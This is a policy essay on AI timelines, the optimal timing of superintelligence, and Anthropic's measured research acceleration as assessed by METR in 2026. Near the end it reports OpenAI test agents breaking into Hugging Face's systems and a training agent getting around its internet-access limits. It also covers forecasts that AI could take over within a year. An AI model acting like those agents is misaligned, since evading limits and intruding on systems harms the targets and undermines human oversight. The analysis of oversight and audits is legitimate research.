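Ord thinks people should spread their probability over a broad range of dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has enough evidence to show that the others are wrong. Many forecasters already do this. Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, gives a 28 percent chance that his threshold is reached during the present American presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for later. By his estimates, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

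Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until the event is imminent.

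He gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 50 percent chance by 2038. By his estimates, delaying the start of a five-year programme from 2026 to 2033 would raise its chance of finishing too late from about 20 percent to 50 percent.

In 2014 Ord advised people to spend the next decade mostly on learning and recruiting. He now wants governments and universities to hedge against early arrival by putting more effort into it than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety hedge too much against early arrival and neglect projects that take five years or more.

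Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. If there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 percent of its value. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI might be too close. Many people have since told him that it led them to work on the subject. He guesses that when the option that looks best before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after considering them. But with Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a five-year project begun in 2026 would keep less than half its value.

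Ord also points out that if AI arrives in 2035, the world will have changed by then. Today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt, and China may have its own strong chip industry, partly because American export controls pushed it to build one. He therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on who is in power now, and to avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

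One can accept Ord's distribution and still think that most people should prepare for early arrival, because an extra hour of work might do more good in that case. If human-level AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, as Cotton-Barratt's first model assumed, and the danger will probably be greater. Work done to prepare for early arrival is also often useful if AI arrives later.

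Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates give people more time to build resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its size by two to six. The date also affects how good the future would be if people kept control of AI. Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to leave a few people with nearly all the power. It would be worth less in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments, China's in particular, would probably have more influence by then.

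On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this, but that donors mostly can't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars that quickly. The percentages come from judgements about world politics and could easily be wrong. The distinction between researchers and donors is more convincing, because it depends only on how fast researchers' time and donors' money can be used.

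By Ord's estimates, AI is one and a half times as likely to arrive between 2031 and 2038 as before 2031. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore the better choice only if it would do more than one and a half times as much good if AI comes early as work aimed at the later period would do if AI comes then. For someone who thinks early arrival is more likely, work aimed at it can be the better choice even if it would do no more good.

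### Resilience instead of emergency measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Fast laboratory progress affects the economy only once the products are in use, and organisations change slowly.

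Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the developer's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Even generative AI, which seemed to spread much faster, was assisting with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours in late 2024, although about 40 percent of American adults had used it by then.

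If this is right, governments will have time to respond to most problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm whatever its source. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and help network defenders use AI. These measures would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose emergency measures such as restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies. Such restrictions would concentrate power and expose much of society to any serious flaw in one of those few models.

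This account is weakest on AI research. An AI company that uses its own systems to write programs doesn't have to persuade hospitals or wait for regulators. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, capabilities could grow very quickly before the rest of the economy has adopted much AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that progress would still depend on real-world experience, which is slow to gather. That is plausible for medicine and law, but less so for programming, where a computer can check much of the work immediately. Criminals are also unlikely to adopt new tools as cautiously as hospitals do.

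In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a list of points on which Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people who wrote *AI 2027* agreed. They agreed that AI is a normal technology so far, but that it would stop being one if companies soon built and deployed a much stronger kind of AGI. They also agreed that governments need to be able to see what is happening inside AI companies. They still disagreed about how likely this stronger AGI is to come soon, but that made little difference to their views on transparency.

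### A halt, because nobody knows the date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, want governments to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without international monitoring. The treaty would also ban research into better AI algorithms.

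Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when the danger will come. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, points out that the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years. The Metaculus estimate for general AI fell from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and then to 2033 a year later. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who need to know the date before acting will never act.

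Yudkowsky and Soares's examples show that forecasters have underestimated the pace of recent progress. I. J. Good and other pioneers made the opposite mistake. Both records support the claim that nobody can name the date, but that claim alone doesn't justify a halt. Ord's 20 percent chance of arrival within five years comes to about 4.4 percent a year. If superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, the yearly chance of extinction would be about 1 in 24, and almost any sacrifice would be justified to avoid it. With a 1 percent chance, the yearly figure would fall to about 1 in 2,300. Because the uncertainty about the date is the same in both cases, the argument for a halt depends mostly on Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence about what superintelligence would do.

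A halt could also backfire, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways. If a halt comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to military laboratories or to countries that ignore the treaty. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, AI may advance much more abruptly once it ends. Or the halt may never end, and governments may keep the surveillance they built to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that all of this is better than extinction, but the strength of that answer again depends on how likely extinction is.

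### How long a delay is worth

In his paper, Bostrom asks when people should want superintelligence to arrive, rather than when it will. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive now will die unless medicine changes completely. A superintelligence that shared human aims might cure ageing.

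In his simplest case, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise gives everyone those 1,400 years. It increases life expectancy if

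(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

In practice, people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage every year. Each year of waiting reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone, but about one person in forty dies of other causes in the meantime and misses the long life. It stops being worth waiting when the risk has fallen to

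(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. For example, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 percent as the risk at which to launch. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The next table gives launch risks calculated from the formula and waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

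| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In most cases the best delay is short. If safety research is fast, most of it is soon done. If it is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

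Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, because people can then test it. In that case the best time to pause is after the system exists but before its general release, usually for a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is partly an argument against early delay, since waiting does less for safety when nobody can examine the system yet.

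The 97 percent figure is sensitive to his assumptions. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, as in one of his later versions, the limit for an immediate launch drops to about 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

The most important assumption is that only people who are alive now count. Extinction then costs 40 years of life per person, and the generations who would never be born are no loss at all. To see how much this matters, suppose that without superintelligence humanity would continue at its present size, and that later generations would live the equivalent of *N* more years at that size. Suppose too that a successful launch changes nothing for them. The highest acceptable risk is then

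1,360 / (1,400 + *N*)

The highest acceptable risk is Bostrom's 97 percent when *N* is zero, 76 percent when *N* is 400 years, 25 percent at 4,000 years, and about 3 percent at 40,000. Someone who gives later generations full weight would therefore accept only a small risk, and would wait a long time to reduce it. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

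In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis first and for never mentioning consent. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does say that it leaves future generations for later work and that its results don't by themselves support any policy, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily miss this. Surgery differs from building superintelligence because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and a failed operation doesn't prevent the patient's grandchildren from being born.

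Every waiting time in the table also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay. In his example, research has to halve the risk almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety. The halvings therefore take about 17 of the 30 months the regulator allows for the whole of development. If research is half as productive as he assumes, they take 34 months, and the regulator can't stay within both limits.

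### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments have to choose among these answers while the facts are still in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts and chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or even harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late for any measure to work.

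Whether a government should act now or wait for more research depends on how much the measure costs. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $50 billion of damage from an AI accident. If the government waits two years, there is a 30 percent chance that research will show the rule to be pointless, and a 5 percent chance that the accident will happen first. Waiting therefore leads to $2.5 billion of damage on average. If the rule costs $1 billion, waiting saves only $0.3 billion on average, so the government should act now. If the rule costs $20 billion, waiting saves $6 billion on average, so it should wait.

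The same uncertainty can therefore justify a measure that imposes little burden immediately and a very burdensome one only later. Requiring reports of serious AI incidents would impose little burden, while a worldwide halt would be about as burdensome as a measure can be. Incident reports would also make the wait more useful by supplying some of the missing evidence.

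## Autumn 2026: measured self-improvement and the opposite decisions taken on it

Some of the missing evidence became available in 2026. Good, Solomonoff and Chalmers had argued from first principles that machines would speed up the design of better machines, and Davidson and Houlden had estimated the effect largely from data on image recognition. By 2026 AI companies had used their own systems for research long enough to start measuring how much faster the work went.

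### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code as in earlier years. It added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Anthropic also reported test results for its AI system, Claude. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. A model from May 2025 made the code roughly three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had audited these figures and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

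Someone who produces eight times as much code doesn't do eight times as much research. METR's Kwa (2026) argued in July that coding tools alone had still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieved, if each line of code was as good as before. The gain depends on how much code contributes to research output. In a simple example that is not Kwa's, output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the amount of everything else, such as choosing experiments. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, gives about 2.8 times the output. If the exponent on code is a quarter instead of a half, output is only 1.7 times as high. Kwa said the conclusion was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed, and noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

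Asking staff how much AI helps them works even less well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that included too few people and asked questions that were too coarse. METR knew from its own research that people judge their own speed badly. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

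In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The projected dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later, while an S-shaped curve through the same figures passes 90 percent in February 2027.

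### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous systems, already had a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July version of the policy has two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

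Reaching the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to stop. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. These preparations take time, so Anthropic has to recognize in advance that it is approaching the threshold.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too close to the maximum for further gains to show (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate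 was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Grace suggested in 2021 that people could deliberately build fire alarms for AI, and this threshold is one. In its first test, the result was so close to the threshold that whether anyone took it as a warning depended on how it was worded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If progress was running at twice the old rate, those sixteen weeks brought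 as much progress as about seven months would have before.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup rose in the meantime. Mowshowitz reports that the company estimated it at 1.5 or more in the September system card (the technical document published with each new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the later card for Haiku 5.5. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

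### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

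METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

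| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2, perhaps as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 |

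Anthropic's threshold is in the middle of the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so these data can't show whether the company had crossed it. The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20 percent faster, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

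An index also has no natural unit. Gaining points twice as fast means making two years of progress in one only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR lists reasons to suspect errors in both directions. The index may overstate progress because it favours tasks that are easy to check, but it may also understate it, because it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

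Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR had data on newer, unreleased models. There were three, and Anthropic had finished training the last in September or October. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded there had been one jump, with Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. People who worry about self-improvement had long warned that AI might speed up research inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed, and here the clearest sign of a speed-up was in data outsiders could not see.

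On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these models' skills, too, were getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers than the index. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

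### What the public could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

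Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He thought that publishing what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster and worsen the danger METR was worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, but readers can't tell how much Anthropic removed for each.

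METR disclosed two events during the assessment that also affect how much readers can rely on its results. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. And one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

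The public evidence shows that scores rose faster after October 2025 under most analyses. It isn't enough to establish a figure as precise as two, or to show much about the cause. On both points, outsiders have to rely mostly on METR's judgment. That judgment carries some weight because METR had sharply criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside METR, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

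### How much of it was AI

METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled, then without that use of AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, none of which would explain why the faster pace lasted. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

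A company also uses computing power to try out ideas, not only to train its finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave this too little weight. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI. With a fixed supply of computing, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace, because ideas come faster than the available computing can test them. If staff really were 12 times as productive, the formula would give a pace 3.9 times the old one, which is above METR's whole range. That is another reason not to take the polls literally.

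Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing for them. If labour and research computing both double, the pace also doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If that share applies to METR's 80 percent, AI's own contribution falls to about 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts it at less than half.

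Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it useful, then without AI neither the purchase nor the acceleration would have happened. But whether the cause was AI or computing still matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires it to be AI, and for policy. Tadepalli concludes that governments could slow the process by restricting research computing, which is easier to count than ideas.

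In July, METR presented a paper, with a commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, on whether the feedback can sustain itself in the longer run. Davidson and Houlden had asked the same question about a company in which AI does all the research and the supply of computing is fixed. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers in such a company produces only 2^0.55 times as much research, or 46 percent more. Progress therefore speeds up only if the next doubling of software takes less than 46 percent more research than the last. At Anthropic, AI still works mainly as an assistant, so the feedback is weaker than it would be in that company, and Anthropic's growing supply of computing makes it hard to tell how strong the feedback would be without that growth.

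METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. One doubling of the pace is consistent with both self-sustaining feedback and feedback that soon fades.

### The sceptics

Several people gave reasons in 2026 to expect the second outcome, or to doubt that there was much feedback at all. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have been so far ahead of earlier models because Anthropic used more computing power for it than the company's own trend would predict. Leaked information about a new tier of larger models fits that explanation. If it is right, progress could slow again once computing power returns to its trend. Anthropic may also prepare its models more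 thoroughly for its own benchmarks than for other people's.

METR's later access addresses part of this, since the three newer models kept up the faster pace and METR looked specifically at training computation. The worry about in-house benchmarks remains, and METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked in a September post where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI can write far more code without getting better at the part of research that limits progress. METR's findings are consistent with this. It heard that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

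The best-known sceptics' objections are compatible with a doubling of pace on well-specified tasks. In September LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, denied that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. If LeCun is right, Anthropic is speeding up work on a method that will not reach the human level, as in Nordmann's example of the brain implants. The strongest reply is that a system that is excellent only at programming and experiments might still help its builders find a different method.

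### Forecasts after the report

Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The wait for a given level of AI depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating. Suppose that level is a certain number of years away at the old pace, and that the pace is now double. The pace might stay there, double again every year, or double each time AI advances by two more years' worth of old progress, in which case each doubling comes sooner than the last. The table shows the wait in each case.

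| Distance at the old pace | Pace stays at double | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 30 years | 15 years | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |

In the last column the wait barely depends on the distance, because the formula gives infinite progress after 17 months. Real research would not do that, for the reasons Ord gives. Nobody knows which row applies, and nobody could tell soon which column was right. After six months the three cases would have produced 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 years' worth of progress, and METR's present measurements are far too rough to detect the difference.

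The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, revised its timelines in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the change as dramatic. The team forecasts two systems. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, can take over AI research but may be able to do little else. A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, could automate all white-collar work, which makes it close to human-level AI. Because a SAR could help build a TED-AI, the team expects TED-AI to follow quickly.

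Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He presents this as a disagreement with the team, which evidently puts it at 50 percent or higher. If nothing is done to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had anything close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to include a SAR, and his forecast for 2027 would have to be lower under the usual, stricter meaning.

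Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human preferences, gave three days of lectures in November and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, he said that AI was on course for very rapid progress and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover is a different event from human-level AI, because it requires systems that are both able and inclined to take over. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

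Mowshowitz complains that many of these people changed their minds too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, so a report confirming it should not have changed anyone's views much. His complaint is fair about people who already believed the companies. But people who suspected them of exaggerating before a share sale had good reason to update when an outside group that had looked at the data confirmed the acceleration. Mowshowitz advises making plans that would work whether or not the decisive events come in 2027.

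### Opposite decisions

Most of the decisions below came in August and September, before METR's report but after the companies had published much of the same evidence. Christiano's decision came after the report.

| Decision | Further premise it needs | What would count against that premise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some of its own training | Its newest systems don't reliably stay within set limits | Safeguards that hold up in hard tests |
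| Amodei asks the industry to slow down together | A company that stops alone only loses its lead | A lead long enough to last through a pause |
| Christiano asks for a pause until safety and security are much better | Takeover could come within about a year | Signs that the acceleration is fading, or that AI systems don't seek control |
| Zuckerberg sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown | Each company will hold back its own unsafe systems | One leading company that doesn't |
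| Six companies and Trump sign a voluntary accord | Companies will let outsiders find and report bad news | Cancelled checks and withheld evidence |
| Trump refuses to slow down | Delay costs more than the danger it would avert | A substantial risk of a disaster nobody can reverse |

OpenAI's pauses depend least on any forecast. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause most other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Norbert Wiener's advice of 1960 would have led to the same decision. If a machine is already acting faster than people can supervise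 it, its owner has a reason to stop it no matter how far away human-level AI is.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relies on the forecast. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first unilaterally. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed.

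Anthropic meanwhile kept speeding up. In June it had said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would just change who was in front. Vinge made the same argument about countries in 1993. The arithmetic supports it if the race is close. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a six-month pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI by only two months. But the argument is also very convenient for a company that is about to sell shares, and every company in the race can use it at the same time.

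Christiano accepts much of Amodei's picture and asks for considerably more. They differ mostly about time. Building trust between rival companies and governments takes years, and there is enough time for that if the danger is five years off but not if it is nine months off. A pause also achieves more when progress is fast, since each month of it holds back what used to be two months' progress. But someone who thinks a temporary surge in computing caused the acceleration would expect it to fade without a pause, and would be reluctant to use up political support on a false alarm.

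Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to put on the brakes, and the Associated Press quoted his vow never to "stifle" AI. Someone can accept every step of the argument about human-level AI and still refuse to slow down, because they think the danger is unlikely enough or fear a foreign rival more. Someone else can refuse because they don't believe the forecast. These reasons lead to the same decision, but different evidence would change it. A measured doubling of pace should sway someone who doubted the forecast, but would probably make someone who fears losing a race want to go faster.

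Zuckerberg's position is between these. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security. Such a delay works well against dangers that come from releasing a product. It does much less about self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model for research, and the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased.

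The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also leaves the decision to the developers. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. METR's work at Anthropic is the best available example of what a voluntary audit can achieve. METR learned things that no outsider had known and was free to publish its overall conclusion. Yet Anthropic chose which evidence the public could see, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised those choices. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the full report.
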